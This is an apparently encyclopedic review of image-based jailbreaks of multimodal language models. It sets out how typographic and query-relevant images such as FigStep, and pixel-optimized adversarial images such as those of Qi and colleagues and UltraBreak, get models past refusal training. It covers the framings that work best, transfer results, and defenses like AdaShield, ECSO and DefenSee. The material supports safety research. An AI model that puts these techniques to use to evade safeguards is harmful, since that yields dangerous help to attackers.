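# Structure-based and perturbation-based jailbreaks of multimodal language models

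## What are the two kinds of image jailbreak, and who drew the line between them?

A multimodal language model accepts images as well as text, so a user can upload a photograph, chart or screenshot and ask about it. Developers train these models to refuse requests for dangerous or illegal help, and a jailbreak is an input that gets a model to answer such a request anyway. The first jailbreaks used only text. From 2023, researchers showed that images can also jailbreak a model, and they have mostly sorted these images into two kinds.

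In a structure-based attack, the image carries harmful meaning that a person could read or recognize. It may be a typographic image, which is a picture of written words, or a query-relevant image, which shows the subject of the harmful request and often has a caption. In a perturbation-based attack, the attacker optimizes the pixel values to change the model's behavior. To a person, the result may look like an ordinary photograph with faint noise. Both names appear to come from a March 2024 paper about a defense, and many researchers use other names or divide the attacks differently.

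### How a picture reaches the language model

A multimodal language model usually has three parts. An image encoder turns the picture into feature vectors, which are lists of numbers that summarize it. A common choice of encoder is CLIP, a network trained on pairs of pictures and captions. A connector then maps the vectors into the language model's input space, where words are also represented. Finally, the language model generates its answer from a single sequence that combines the mapped vectors with the user's text.

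*Safety of Multimodal Large Language Models on Images and Texts* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) lists three common types of connector. LLaVA, an open model used in many of these studies, uses a linear projection. InstructBLIP uses a set of learned query vectors that extract information from the encoder's features. OpenFlamingo uses cross-attention, which gives the language model's layers direct access to image features without adding them to the sequence of words.

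Jain, Arık and Thakur (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, write the chain as three steps:

$$Z_i = E_i(X_i), \qquad Z_{\text{joint}} = f_{\text{fuse}}(Z_1, \ldots, Z_n), \qquad Y = g(Z_{\text{joint}})$$

Here $X_i$ is one input, such as the image or the text, $E_i$ is its encoder, $f_{\text{fuse}}$ combines the encoded inputs, and $g$ generates the output $Y$. The image therefore affects the answer without passing through the text box. An attacker can put a legible request in the picture for the model to read, or can tune the pixels until $Z_{\text{joint}}$ pushes $g$ toward an answer the model would otherwise withhold.

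Safety training covers images poorly because most of it used text. Jain and colleagues observe that safety alignment, the training that makes a model refuse, is commonly strongest for text. According to Liu and colleagues, models built on a safety-trained language model usually reject a malicious instruction when it is typed but obey it when it appears in an image. Adding vision can also weaken a model's existing refusals. Liu and colleagues' survey cites an experiment in which fine-tuning a safety-trained Llama 2 model on LLaVA's instruction data degraded its alignment. In *MMJ-Bench*, Weng, Xu and colleagues (2024) add that images are vulnerable because they are continuous and high-dimensional inputs. An attacker can adjust a very large number of pixel values, each by a tiny amount, whereas text changes only in whole words or pieces of words.

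### Access and success rates

With white-box access, an attacker can see the model's weights and compute gradients, which show how to change each pixel to make a given output more likely. With black-box access, the attacker can only send inputs and read outputs, as customers of a commercial service do. Jain and colleagues also have a gray-box category for partial knowledge, which can arise with multimodal models because a company may keep its language model secret but use a public image encoder. An attack image transfers if it was made on one model and also works on another. Of the 65 works that Jain and colleagues tabulate, which cover other attacks as well as jailbreaks, 36 assume black-box access, 16 white-box, 4 gray-box, and 9 a mix.

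The standard measure of an attack is its attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests that a judge counts as answered. Weng and colleagues define it over a set $D_h$ of pairs, each with an image $x_i$ and a harmful query $x_t$:

$$\text{ASR}(D_h) = \frac{1}{|D_h|} \sum_{(x_i, x_t) \in D_h} \mathbb{I}(F(x_i, x_t))$$

$F$ is the model, and $\mathbb{I}$ equals 1 if the attack succeeds and 0 if it fails. Deciding what counts as success is hard. The judge may be a person, a list of refusal phrases or another language model, and the choice can greatly change the attack success rate (ASR). In *AdaShield*, Wang, Liu and colleagues scored undefended models in two ways. On MiniGPT-v2, one typographic attack had an ASR of 95.71% when scored by a search for stock refusal phrases, and 3.33% when a GPT model checked whether the answer addressed the request. On LLaVA-1.5, the phrase search gave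 the lower ASR, 70.47% compared with 87.21% for the GPT check. Comparing ASRs across papers that used different judges is therefore close to meaningless.

### AdaShield's two definitions

The names "structure-based" and "perturbation-based" come from the paper on AdaShield, a defense that places a safety instruction ahead of the user's input. Wang and colleagues had to specify which attacks the defense was for. In their account, perturbation-based attacks disrupt a model's safety alignment with adversarial images, which are pictures with small computed changes. They regard these as a variant of the long-known attacks on image classifiers. Structure-based attacks move the harmful content from the text into a picture, either by typesetting it as words or by having an image generator draw it. Their two test cases are FigStep, which renders a request as typeset words, and an attack that uses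 query-relevant images. In both, the accompanying text is harmless.

Wang and colleagues drew the line there based on which attacks existing defenses could stop. They argued that purification (processing an image to remove adversarial pixel patterns before it reaches the model) and adversarial training (training a model on attack examples) had already proved effective against perturbations, but that purifiers lose most of their value against content with a meaning of its own. That expectation makes sense because a filter that removes faint noise leaves a printed sentence readable. They therefore called defense against structure-based attacks unexplored and proposed AdaShield to fill the gap.

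The reasoning is sensible, but the AdaShield paper offers thin evidence for it. It cites earlier work for the claim that purifiers succeed against perturbation-based attacks and fail against structure-based ones. Its main experiments compare AdaShield with a fixed defense prompt and with a system that detects and rewrites harmful answers, neither of which is a purifier. It also lists as a limitation that AdaShield handles only structure-based attacks. So the division began as a way to define one paper's scope, and later authors have tended to repeat it as though it were settled. *Enhanced MLLM Black-Box Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (Zhong, Fok and Thing, 2025) credits the two categories to AdaShield and likewise describes perturbation-based attacks as well studied and open to effective defense.

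No earlier use of the two names together is known, but the idea behind them is older. A survey by Liu and colleagues, first posted in February 2024, divides malicious images into "adversarial attack" and "visual prompt injection", which adds malicious raw text to an image. The same five people had published the query-relevant attack in 2023. Visual prompt injection does not fully match AdaShield's definition, which requires harmful content. In one of the survey's examples, a false statement of nationality written on a portrait led a model to disclose personal details it should have protected, though the words themselves were not harmful.

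Both kinds of attack have precursors from before multimodal chatbots. Perturbation-based attacks descend from adversarial examples, which are images with small changes that make a classifier give the wrong label. *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models*, an August 2024 survey that adopted the term "structure-based", relates structure-based attacks to typographic attacks on CLIP, in which misleading words laid over a picture cause the network to misclassify it. The survey applies the term to the format and presentation of text within images, whereas AdaShield also applies it to generated pictures.

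### Other names and other divisions

Weng and colleagues divide nearly the same attacks into generation-based attacks, where the attacker creates a new image that embeds the harmful content, and optimization-based attacks, where the attacker computes a perturbation. *JailbreakZoo* (2024), a survey, has three categories. Prompt-to-image injection moves the harmful request into a picture. Prompt-image perturbation injection perturbs the image and text together. In proxy model transfer, the attacker makes the image on a stand-in model, then uses it against the target. The last two categories overlap, because the survey puts the optimized images of Qi and colleagues under perturbation injection but also notes how well such images transfer between models.

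Jain and colleagues classify attacks by what the attacker wants. Their four families are integrity attacks, which make a model's answers wrong; safety and jailbreak attacks, which draw out forbidden content; control and injection attacks, which make the model follow an attacker's instructions instead of the user's; and poisoning and backdoor attacks, which corrupt the model during training. They classify the attacker's access to the model separately, so FigStep, which is black-box, and the work of Qi and colleagues, which is white-box, belong to the same family. They class AttackVLM, a method that perturbs images to obtain a chosen response, as an integrity attack rather than a jailbreak, even though Wang and colleagues gave it as an example of a perturbation-based attack and Weng and colleagues tested it as a jailbreak.

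Later papers have not settled on one set of terms. *Dressed in Authority* (2026) and *A Multimodal Automatic Redteaming Evaluation based on Atomic Jailbreak Strategy Decoupling* (2026) both pair AdaShield's "perturbation-based" with MMJ-Bench's "generation-based". *Conceal, Reconstruct, Jailbreak* (2026) sorts attacks only by the attacker's access to the model. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) distinguish prompt-level perturbations, image-level perturbations and agent-based transfer. One can also sort attacks and defenses by the stage where they act: the input, the encoder, the generator or the output.

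| Source | Picture with readable harmful content | Picture with optimized pixels | Basis of the division |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | visual prompt injection | adversarial attack | how the attacker alters the image |
| Wang and colleagues | structure-based | perturbation-based | harmful content against computed changes |
| *JailbreakZoo* | prompt-to-image injection | prompt-image perturbation injection, or proxy model transfer | technique, and use of a stand-in model |
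| Weng and colleagues | generation-based | optimization-based | how the attacker makes the image |
| *Dressed in Authority* | generation-based | perturbation-based | how the attacker makes the image |
| Jain and colleagues | safety and jailbreak | safety and jailbreak, if the aim is forbidden content | the attacker's objective |

*StructBreak* (2026) divides existing attacks into typographic attacks and adversarial perturbations, then presents an attack as neither because it hides no text in the image and adds no pixel noise. The attack instead embeds malicious intent in a complicated visual structure. If a person can follow that structure and recognize the intent, the image is structure-based in the broad sense. It looks like a third kind mainly because the label "typographic" narrows the structure-based category to pictures of words.

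### Three questions behind one label

The two-way division combines three separate questions: what the image contains, how someone made it, and what access to the model the attacker needed. These are easy to confuse in the best-known cases because all three answers put the attack in the same category. FigStep uses ordinary typesetting to put readable text in an image and doesn't need the model's weights. Qi and colleagues used gradients from a model they could inspect to compute a pattern with no legible request.

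*DefenSee* (Wang, Fok and Thing, 2025) keeps AdaShield's two categories but combines all three answers in one description: perturbation-based attacks typically use gradient-based optimization to make small, imperceptible changes to harmless-looking inputs, mostly with white-box or partly white-box access. It classes Arondight as perturbation-based, although this testing tool uses reinforcement learning to generate adversarial combinations of image and text, and its main result is against GPT-4, whose weights are not public.

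Access is the easiest of the three to separate from the others. Weng and colleagues describe two ways to run an optimization-based attack on a black-box model. The attacker can optimize the image on a surrogate model and rely on it to transfer to the target, or query the target many times and estimate the gradient from its answers. Zhong and colleagues therefore treat white-box versus black-box as a second division that cuts across the first. The distinction matters to a company that keeps its model's weights secret, because secrecy prevents attackers from computing gradients directly but doesn't stop transfer, and it doesn't affect attacks that use words typed into a picture.

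Classifying an attack by what its image shows can also give a different result from classifying it by how the image was made. The attack HADES generates a recognizable picture and optimizes it by refining the image generator's prompt over many rounds, without computing individual pixel values. The full version of HADES also joins this picture to an image made with gradients, so a single input contains both kinds. An attack by Shayegani and colleagues is hard to classify for a different reason. It optimizes a harmless-looking image until the encoder represents it much like a harmful one, which requires access to the encoder but not to the language model. Weng and colleagues cite it among the generation-based attacks in their introduction but list it as optimization-based in their catalog of methods.

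## How do structure-based attacks work, and what stops them?

The researchers who introduced structure-based attacks said the attacks worked because safety training covered typed text but not images, and several defenses build on that explanation. A large test in August 2026 suggests that the explanation fits newer models poorly, and that the wording of a request matters more than whether it is sent as text or an image.

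### FigStep

*FigStep* (Gong, Ran and colleagues, 2023; published at AAAI in 2025) described the best-known attack of this kind. The attacker rewords a forbidden question as the heading of an unfinished list and turns it into an image. The attacker then asks the model to fill in the list, using neutral text that doesn't name the subject. The researchers prepared fifty such inputs in under a minute.

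The FigStep test used 500 questions, written by GPT-4, on ten topics that OpenAI's and Meta's usage policies restrict. It covered six open models from the LLaVA, MiniGPT-4 and CogVLM families. The average ASR was 44.8% when the questions were typed as plain text and 82.5% with FigStep. People judged the answers, and an attack counted as successful if any of five tries worked, which raises the ASR somewhat. On a 50-question subset, a single try worked 82% of the time on a LLaVA model and about 60% of the time on a MiniGPT-4 model and on CogVLM.

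The models behind the average also had very different starting rates. On a MiniGPT-4 model built on Vicuna-13B, a language model with weak safety training, plain text already succeeded 83.4% of the time, and FigStep added only 1.8 points. On a MiniGPT-4 model built on Llama 2, which Meta had trained much more carefully to refuse, ASR rose from 23.8% to 82.6%. CogVLM went from 8.2% to 87.0%, but its starting rate was low mostly because the model was confused by typed questions and often replied that the image contained no such information.

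Gong and colleagues attributed these results to developers having aligned image features with text in meaning but not in safety. The connector learns to pass on what a picture means, so the model can read the words in it, but the model was never taught to refuse harmful requests that arrive as images. To support this, they plotted the models' internal representations of harmful and harmless questions. In LLaVA and MiniGPT-4, the two groups were separate when the questions were typed but overlapped when they were sent as FigStep images. In CogVLM, the groups overlapped in both formats and FigStep still worked well, so the loss of separation can't fully explain the attack's success.

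Their ablation, which took the attack apart on the 50-question subset, is more informative:

| Input | LLaVA | MiniGPT-4 | CogVLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question, typed | 32% | 18% | 10% |
| Question, as a picture | 0% | 26% | 4% |
| FigStep's words, all typed | 60% | 30% | 0% |
| FigStep | 92% | 90% | 82% |

The last two rows support the explanation, since the image version did far better on every model with the same words. The first two rows do not, since putting the bare question in a picture made the attack weaker on two of the three models. FigStep needed both the image and the unfinished list, which gives the model items to fill in instead of a question it might refuse.

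### Three quick fixes that failed

Gong and colleagues also tried a text filter, added noise and a system prompt, which is a standing instruction placed ahead of the conversation.

The text filter used software to read the words in the image and passed them to a harm classifier. The software detected the text about 89% of the time. But Llama 2, acting as the classifier, classified only 40% of the extracted text as harmful, and OpenAI's moderation tool flagged only 30%, so the filter failed mainly because the classifiers missed harmful text. A variant with faint text, meant to escape the reading software, still had an attack success rate between 52% and 68%.

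Adding noise to the image failed because the letters were large and contrasted sharply with the background. The attack success rate (ASR) stayed at 92% on LLaVA and fell by 4 to 6 points on MiniGPT-4 and CogVLM. The system prompt told the model to check the image for harmful instructions and refuse them. It lowered ASR from 90% to 80% on MiniGPT-4 and from 82% to 64% on CogVLM, but made no difference on LLaVA. Such an instruction helps only if the model recognizes the harm and then refuses, which these models often failed to do.

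Filtering had more effect in a commercial product. OpenAI had said that it ran text recognition on images sent to GPT-4V, its first GPT-4 model with vision, and FigStep's ASR on that model was 34%. When the researchers split the words across several images so that no single image held a harmful phrase, ASR rose to 70%.

### Query-relevant images

*MM-SafetyBench* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) reports that LLaVA-1.5 gave harmful answers to questions about illegal activities only 5.1% of the time when they were paired with an unrelated photograph, but much more often when the picture showed the subject of the question.

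They built a benchmark of 1,680 questions in 13 scenarios, including fraud, hate speech, malware and financial advice. For each question, they replaced the key phrase with a reference to the image and made three images: a picture of the phrase generated by Stable Diffusion, a typographic image of the phrase, and the two joined together. That gave 5,040 image-text pairs.

On the smaller version of LLaVA-1.5, the original questions without an image had an average attack success rate of 41.0%. The generated pictures raised it to 45.4%, the typographic images to 71.5%, and the combined images to 72.1%. Nearly all of the combined images' effect came from the words in them. The larger version showed the same pattern.

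These averages understate the effect on plainly harmful requests because they include legal, financial and health scenarios, where the model failed 79% to 92% of questions even without an image. In those scenarios, an answer counts as unsafe if it lacks a disclaimer and a risk warning. For illegal activity, the typographic image raised ASR from 5.3% to 79.4%. Liu and colleagues suggested that a relevant picture activates the connection between vision and language, and that developers had trained this connection on data without safety examples. This is a hypothesis, as is FigStep's similar explanation.

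Liu and colleagues also tried a one-sentence safety prompt. On a smaller version of the benchmark, it cut the attack success rate against LLaVA-1.5 from 77.3% to 15.7%, a much better result than Gong and colleagues got from their system prompt. It helped other models less, which Liu and colleagues attributed to weaker instruction-following.

### AdaShield: better safety prompts

AdaShield, whose paper gave structure-based attacks their name, extends the safety prompt. Wang, Liu and colleagues wrote a fixed prompt that instructs the model to check the image for harmful text or objects, consider the image and text together, reply with a set apology if the request is harmful, and otherwise answer normally.

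The adaptive version starts from this prompt and has a second language model improve it. Whenever the protected model gives a harmful answer, the second model receives the failed prompt and the answer, and writes a new prompt, often with rules for that type of request. The successful prompts go into a pool. When a user sends a query, the system finds the most similar harmful query from its training set and adds the prompt stored for it. If nothing is similar enough, it adds no prompt.

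With a GPT model as judge, FigStep's attack success rate on LLaVA-1.5 fell from 87.2% to 35.6% with the fixed prompt and 22.3% with the adaptive one. The rate for query-relevant images fell from 67.7% to 20.6% and 15.4%, respectively. CogVLM improved even more, and FigStep's success rate on it fell to zero with both prompts.

One of the paper's lessons for prompt design is less well supported. Wang, Liu and colleagues concluded that a defense prompt must specify the form of the refusal, because a prompt that only told the model not to engage left ASR at 80.8% for FigStep on CogVLM. But in that comparison they counted an attack as blocked when the answer contained a stock refusal phrase, which favors prompts that supply such a phrase.

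AdaShield assumes that the model can read the picture, tell harmful content from harmless, and follow a long instruction without applying it to everything. MiniGPT-v2 applied the fixed prompt too broadly and nearly stopped answering anything. Its ASR was zero, but its score on MM-Vet, a test of ordinary image questions, fell from 14.8 to 1.4. The adaptive version kept the score at 13.9 by not adding a defense prompt to most harmless queries. But it also assumes that new attacks will resemble those in the training set, since an unfamiliar one may get no defense prompt.

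### ECSO and DefenSee: turning the picture into text

If safety training works on text but fails on images, one defense is to remove the image. Gou, Chen and colleagues (2024) built ECSO on this idea in *Eyes Closed, Safety On*. They gave five models harmful typed questions paired with harmless photographs, and four gave harmless answers only about 20% of the time. Without the photographs, all five did so nearly 100% of the time. The models could also usually recognize their own unsafe answers, and LLaVA-1.5 did so with over 95% accuracy.

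ECSO has the model answer as usual and then judge whether its answer is harmful. If it is, the model describes the image in words, keeping the details relevant to the user's question. It then answers the question again from the description instead of the image, with instructions to be harmless and ethical.

On LLaVA-1.5, ECSO raised the share of harmless answers by 42.2 points, to 90.3%, for MM-SafetyBench's typographic images and by 37.6 points, to 86.4%, for its combined images. These results cover only eight of the 13 scenarios. Gou and colleagues dropped the other five because language models did poorly on them even without images, and ECSO can't restore a refusal that the language model never learned. They acknowledge this as the method's main limitation.

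DefenSee, from December 2025, describes the image before the model answers. Wang, Fok and Thing use one program to mark the regions of each picture that most attract a vision model's attention, another to cut out the foreground, and a third to read any text. GPT-4o describes the processed pictures. The protected model then receives the descriptions, the extracted text and the user's words in a template with instructions to look for harmful intent. As in AdaShield, a similarity check determines whether to apply the defense.

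The comparison of DefenSee with the earlier defenses used two older models and all of MM-SafetyBench. Attack success rate (ASR) is the average of the rates measured by a search for refusal phrases and by a GPT-4o judge. False refusals are the share of harmless MM-Vet questions that the system refused.

| Defense | ASR, MiniGPT-4 | ASR, LLaVA | False refusals, MiniGPT-4 | False refusals, LLaVA | Seconds per query |
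|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.3% | 40.7% | – | – | 5.2 |
| ECSO | 43.0% | 35.1% | 3.9% | 3.2% | over 15 |
| AdaShield, fixed | 10.3% | 0.5% | 19.0% | 30.3% | 5.2 |
| AdaShield, adaptive | 8.1% | 0.2% | 13.1% | 28.2% | 5.3 |
| DefenSee | 1.4% | 0.1% | 12.2% | 13.8% | 6.7 |

DefenSee stopped nearly every attack, but it also refused one harmless question in eight, which would frustrate most users. It is also unclear which parts of the system stop the attacks. Removing any one of the three image-processing steps raised the attack success rate from 1.8% to at most 2.3%, and no test separated the effect of GPT-4o's descriptions from that of the warning template. The descriptions may account for some of the protection, because GPT-4o interprets images much better than either protected model.

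ECSO may have scored poorly partly because of how it was tested. It writes a new, safe answer where the other two defenses issue a stock refusal, and a search for refusal phrases can count such an answer as a successful attack. The retest also included the scenarios that Gou and colleagues had left out. Wang, Fok and Thing blame ECSO's reliance on the model to judge itself. They present DefenSee as free of that weakness, but it also leaves the final decision to the protected model. Both defenses assume that a model that misses harm in a picture will recognize it when it is put into words.

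### Does the image itself weaken refusals?

The attacks in FigStep and MM-SafetyBench add an image to a typed question, change its wording and move the harmful phrase, all at once. *MMJailBench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) varied these factors separately. It combined each of 272 harmful goals with six ways of framing the request, five kinds of visual context and two instruction carriers (typed text or an image of the same text). It then tested 16 models on all 16,320 resulting inputs.

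GPT-5 scored every answer for harmfulness from 1 to 5, and a score of 4 or more counted as a successful attack. The average attack success rate (ASR) ranged from 2.17% for GPT-5 to 78.38% for GLM-4.6V, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 8.96%. GPT-5 also graded its own answers, but in a check against human experts, its scores gave an ASR within 0.3 points of theirs.

Comparing carriers fairly requires a correction for misreading. A model that can't make out the words in an image will not give a harmful answer, and so looks safe. Liu and colleagues had already seen this in 2023, when a model called IDEFICS appeared safe because its replies were irrelevant. Wang, Wang and colleagues therefore also computed a conditional attack success rate, which leaves out answers where the model misunderstood the input:

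$$\text{CASR} = \frac{N_{\text{success}}}{N - N_{\text{mismatch}}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of answers, $N_{\text{success}}$ the number of successful attacks, and $N_{\text{mismatch}}$ the number of misunderstandings. Typed instructions had an ASR of 50.7% and instructions in images 40.6%. The correction raised these to 50.9% and 42.3%. Misreading therefore accounts for only about 1.5 points of a 10-point gap, and the gap is in the opposite direction to what FigStep's explanation predicts. Typed instructions also had a higher average ASR in all 18 of the benchmark's narrower categories of harm.

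| Factor | Highest average ASR | Lowest average ASR | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framing | fictional story, 64.4% | system role, 23.0% | 41.4 |
| Instruction carrier | typed text, 50.7% | image of text, 40.6% | 10.1 |
| Visual context | authorization document, 47.7% | dangerous scene, 43.2% | 4.5 |

Of the factors an attacker can vary without changing the goal, framing mattered most. ASR averaged 60.0% for requests to complete a set structure, 57.3% for academic analysis, 37.4% for code, and 31.7% for discussion of harm under a safety rationale. The gap could be much larger on a single model. Qwen2.5-VL-7B had an ASR of 0.7% under the system-role framing and 91.4% under the academic one. On 14 of the 16 models, ASR had a wider range across goals than across framings, although a range over 272 goals tends to be wider than one over six framings.

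FigStep's unfinished list asks the model to complete a fixed structure, which was also the most effective framing against GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. These results suggest that much of the apparent weakness to images in 2023 may have been a weakness to this framing. The image still helped against the models of the time, since the older ablation found that FigStep's words were less effective when typed.

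Visual context had a smaller but fairly consistent effect. With no image, ASR was 34.8%. An authorization document raised it by 13.0 points, an identity credential by 10.5, a work scene by 10.1, a professional role by 8.8 and a dangerous scene by 8.5. Blank, noisy and nature images added at most 2.2 points. The presence of an image alone therefore hardly mattered, and images that made a request look legitimate raised ASR more than images of the danger. By contrast, in ECSO's experiment on older models, harmless photographs were enough to undo most refusals, though the two test sets differ.

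The carrier's effect also depends heavily on the model. Switching between typed text and an image changed ASR by 50.5 points on LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 and by about 34 points on Kimi K2.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, but by less than one point on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

Two studies of harmless or injected instructions suggest that models can be more likely to follow an instruction in an image when it appears alone. In *Render Before Reading* (2026), six models almost always followed an instruction that arrived alone, whether it was typed or in an image. When a typed instruction conflicted with one in an image, they followed the typed one 2 to 300 times as often. *What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels?* (2026) found that, for commands hidden in documents, the difference in how often models obeyed text and image versions depended on the model and the command. A Qwen model obeyed some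 image commands far more often when they were alone on a page.

Chen, Dawoud and colleagues (2026) found evidence that images still help attackers. In *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?*, they tested FigStep and three other attack families on five models. On most of the models, bare harmful requests rarely succeeded, with or without an unrelated picture, while the attack images raised ASR substantially. But each attack came with its own text, so this comparison doesn't separate the effects of image and framing as cleanly as MMJailBench does. In a tighter test, they kept the instruction identical and swapped the pictures between queries so that each picture no longer matched its query. ASR fell by about 12 points on Qwen3-VL-8B, but no other model showed a clear effect. On Gemma-3-4B, images that differed only in padding and borders had a 19-point gap in ASR, which is a reason to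 be careful with any explanation based on comparing two images.

MMJailBench casts doubt on the idea behind ECSO and DefenSee, which is that turning a picture into words helps because models refuse typed requests more reliably than pictured ones. On average, the 16 models it tested refused pictured requests more reliably. Describing the image could still help by exposing a misleading document or by prompting the model to check again, but neither defense's paper tested this on models like these.

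## How do perturbation-based attacks work, and what stops them?

In a perturbation-based attack, the attacker usually types the harmful request as ordinary text and sends an optimized image with it. With white-box access, this has worked on most of the open models researchers have attacked. Researchers disagree about how well such images work on models the attacker can't inspect. The main defenses work well against existing attack images, but there is much less evidence that they work against attackers who know which defense is in use.

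### Why pixels are easier to optimize than words

Perturbation-based attacks adapt adversarial examples, the slightly altered images that researchers first used to fool classifiers. The attacker uses gradients to shift every pixel slightly in the direction that helps the attack, then repeats the process.

Text can't be changed in such small steps, so an attacker has to try replacement words and keep the ones that help. In *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models*, Qi, Henderson and colleagues (2023) compared the two search spaces on MiniGPT-4, which converts a small color image into 32 tokens, the units a language model takes as input. The image can take about $10^{362507}$ different forms, while 32 tokens of text from a 10,000-word vocabulary allow only $10^{128}$. The image space probably contains many more inputs that work. Its size alone doesn't make it easier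 to search, but the attacker can follow gradients to those inputs.

Qi and colleagues also ran their attack with optimized text of the same length instead of an image. The text version took about 12 times as much computation as the image version and worked less well. On requests involving violence or crime, it lowered compliance from 50.1% to 24.0%. They cautioned that better methods of optimizing text might narrow the gap.

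### One image, many requests

The attack starts from a small set of harmful sentences $y_1, \ldots, y_m$ and looks for the image that makes the model most likely to write them:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = \arg\min_{\hat{x} \in \mathcal{B}} \sum_{i=1}^{m} -\log p(y_i \mid \hat{x})$$

Here $p(y_i \mid \hat{x})$ is the probability that the model writes sentence $y_i$ after seeing image $\hat{x}$, and $\mathcal{B}$ is the set of images the attacker allows. Less likely sentences add more to the sum. Raising a sentence's probability from one in a million to one in a thousand cuts its term from 13.8 to 6.9.

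An attacker who wants the image to look normal can start from a photograph and change each pixel value by at most $\varepsilon$. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value between 0 and 255. With $\varepsilon = 16/255$, the attacker can raise or lower all of these values at once, each by at most 16, or about 6% of the range. Qi and colleagues started from a photograph of a panda for the limited attacks and from random noise for the unlimited one.

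One attack optimized an image using only 66 sentences that insulted a gender, a race and humanity in general. The researchers were surprised that the image also weakened the model's refusals on subjects the sentences never mentioned, including disinformation and violent crime. They compared the attack to prompt tuning, in which developers leave a model's weights alone and optimize an input placed before the user's text until the model performs a new task. In the attack, the image is the tuned input and the insults are the training examples. The analogy describes the procedure well, but it doesn't explain why an image tuned on insults should also get the model to give instructions for crimes.

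To measure the effect on MiniGPT-4, the researchers wrote 40 harmful requests, sampled ten answers to each and judged them by hand:

| Type of request | Harmless image | Attack image, $\varepsilon = 16/255$ | Attack image, no limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity attack | 26.2% | 61.5% | 78.5% |
| Disinformation | 48.9% | 58.9% | 91.1% |
| Violence or crime | 50.1% | 80.0% | 84.0% |
| Malice toward humanity | 20.0% | 50.0% | 63.3% |

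MiniGPT-4 was an easy target. It complied with half of the requests about violence or crime even when the image was a harmless panda.

A larger automated test used 1,225 text prompts that tend to draw toxic continuations. The share of toxic outputs was 34.8% with the harmless image, 53.6% at $\varepsilon = 16/255$ and 67.2% at $\varepsilon = 64/255$. Removing the limit gave no further increase. The attack also worked on a LLaVA model built on Llama 2, which had better safety training, raising the share from 9.2% to 52.3%. But a toxic continuation is a weaker failure than useful help with a crime, and the difference matters in the dispute over transfer.

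### Do attack images transfer?

Qi and colleagues found that attack images made on one model had some effect on others. An image made on MiniGPT-4 raised LLaVA's rate of toxic outputs from 9.2% to only 17.9%, compared with 52.3% for an image made on LLaVA itself. On InstructBLIP, which uses the same language model as MiniGPT-4, the rate rose from 34.2% to 57.5%. For each pair of models, they reported the strongest of four attack images, so the figures somewhat overstate the transfer an attacker could rely on.

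A much larger study, *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues, 2024), found almost no transfer among more than 40 open models that differed in their encoders, language models and training data. It also used a stricter definition of success, which required an answer to be both harmful and useful to the attacker. Every image jailbroke the model it was optimized against, but hardly any worked on other models, even those with the same encoder or language model. Images optimized against eight models at once jailbroke all eight but no other models.

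The exceptions involved very similar models. In one case, two models started from identical weights, but one had extra training data. An image made on one raised the other's harmfulness score from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% on the model it was made on. Images made on eight close relatives of the target model worked almost perfectly on most targets, but failed on one whose developers had trained the connector separately before the rest of the model. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore suspected that transfer depends largely on how image features enter the language model.

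Schaeffer and colleagues also questioned an earlier report of successful transfer by Niu and colleagues, who had counted any answer without a stock refusal as a success and not measured how often the models complied without an attack. When Schaeffer's group sent one of that paper's example requests to LLaVA with no image, they got nearly the same harmful answer.

*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) proposes an explanation. Suppose a network computes $f(x) = w \cdot \phi(x)$, where $\phi$ turns the input into an internal vector and $w$ turns that vector into an output. A second network can give identical outputs while using a transformed internal vector, $Q^{-1}\phi(x)$, and a matching readout, $Q^{T}w$. Any change to the input $x$ changes both outputs equally. But a change $\delta$ made directly to the internal vector shifts the first output by $w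 \cdot \delta$ and the second by $w \cdot (Q\delta)$, and these shifts can be very different.

If $Q$ is a random rotation in $H$ dimensions and $\delta$ is the best attack on the first network, the average size of the effect on the second, as a share of the effect on the first, is roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi H}}$$

For $H = 4096$, a common size in language models, this is about 1%. The effect is also as likely to help the second network as to harm it.

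Gupta and colleagues argue that all language models take text as input, while an image reaches the language model as vectors that depend on each model's connector. In their tests, text optimized on two models succeeded up to 100% of the time on some of 14 other models but failed completely on some. Images transferred only between models that represented them similarly. The argument is incomplete, because pixels are also a shared input, and adversarial images often transfer between classifiers.

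In February 2026, the UltraBreak attack achieved much stronger transfer (Cui, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*). The researchers made a single image on Qwen2-VL-7B and tested it on five other open models from the Qwen, LLaVA, Kimi and GLM families. They also tested the attack on three commercial models, leaving out the most harmful requests. The table shows average attack success rates (ASRs) on models other than the one used to make the image.

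| Test set | No attack | Qi and colleagues' attack | UltraBreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeBench, five open models | 40.6% | 41.5% | 71.1% |
| AdvBench, five open models | 6.0% | 5.6% | 52.2% |
| MM-SafetyBench, five open models | 35.1% | 28.2% | 58.5% |
| Mixed subset, three commercial models | 20.0% | 11.5% | 32.3% |

The comparison with the older attack is less informative about transfer than it looks, because that attack failed even on Qwen2-VL-7B, the model used to make the image. Its ASR there on SafeBench was only 1%, compared with 18.4% with no attack. UMK, which optimizes an image and text together, is a better example of failed transfer. Its ASR was 97.8% on Qwen2-VL-7B but averaged 20.0% on the other open models, half the rate with no attack.

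Part of UltraBreak's success comes from wording that it adds to the typed request. Cui and colleagues measured this on four of the five open models. On AdvBench, the wording alone had an average ASR of 25.5%, and adding the image raised it to 57.6%. How much each contributed varied widely between models. On a LLaVA model, the wording alone reached 91.2% and the image added less than two points. On Qwen2.5-VL, the image raised the ASR from 0.4% to 35.8%, which is hard to explain except as transfer.

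The gains on commercial models were smaller. ASR rose from 26% to 39% on GPT-4.1 nano, from 28% to 42% on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and from 6% to 16% on Claude 3 Haiku. All three were small, inexpensive models, and their developers have since released much stronger ones.

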